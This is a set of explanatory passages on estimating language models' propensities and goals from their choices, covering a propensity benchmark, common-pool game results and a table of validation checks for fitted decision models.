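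Romero-Alvarado and colleagues wrote easy questions so that ability would interfere little with measuring propensities. Each question has three options. Two match opposite biases, and the third matches neither. The questions cover risk aversion, introversion, a preference for red over blue, and the tendency to answer without knowing. They then prompted six families of models to lean one way or the other. They report that propensities estimated on one benchmark predicted behaviour on held-out tasks, and that combining propensities with capabilities predicted it better than using either alone. Their results on existing benchmarks show that the gain can be small when the questions weren't designed to measure propensities. The method also relies on GPT-4.1 to set the limits of each band, and errors in those limits shift the estimated propensity.

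### What the checks can catch

The two players who contributed 43% of the time show why it matters to separate goal from habit correctly. Habits and concern for the environment explained the original choice equally well, but they predict different choices if a later version of the language model plans perfectly and loses its other habits while keeping its goal and precision. That version will contribute 88% of the time if habits caused the low contributions, but still 43% of the time if concern for the environment caused them.

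Researchers have four main ways to check a model with many parameters:

| Check | What it can expose | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting held-out choices | Parameters that only fit chance variation | A habit mistaken for a goal, if both predict the same choices |
| Transfer to another task | Parameters that apply to one task only | Habits that carry over together with the goal |
| Known instructed goals | Estimates that don't follow a change of goal | Whether the method failed or the language model ignored the instruction |
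| Recovery from simulated data | Parameters that the task can't determine | Differences between the assumed decision rule and the real one |

Held-out prediction is the most common check and the weakest for this purpose, especially when the baseline is easy to beat. Transfer, which means using a model's estimates to predict choices in a new task, is more demanding. The estimates from the fifteen choice tests looked reasonable, but Abels and colleagues found that they predicted play poorly. A sharper transfer test would carry over only the preferences and re-estimate the habits in the new task, then do the reverse, to see which of the two was responsible for any success.

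Combining the last two checks could explain the environmental weight of 0.42. Abels and colleagues don't report recovery from simulated data, but a researcher could simulate players who care only about the environment, have them play the common-pool scenarios and apply the same estimation. An estimate near 0.42 would mean the game or the prior produced the low weight, while one near 1 would mean the language models behaved differently from such players.

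Even successful recovery assumes that the simulated players follow the fitted rule. The optimal program in the button task follows a different one. It always presses the available button with the highest probability and has no tendency to repeat itself, but the fit gave it an inertia of 0.65, higher than that of people. The fitted rule is probably responsible, because it makes players respond weakly to evidence early in a game, whereas the program responds fully from the start. Since the program usually returns to a button that has just come up red, inertia can compensate for the weak early response. Despite the false inertia estimate, the fitted rule predicted the program's choices far better than the baseline did.
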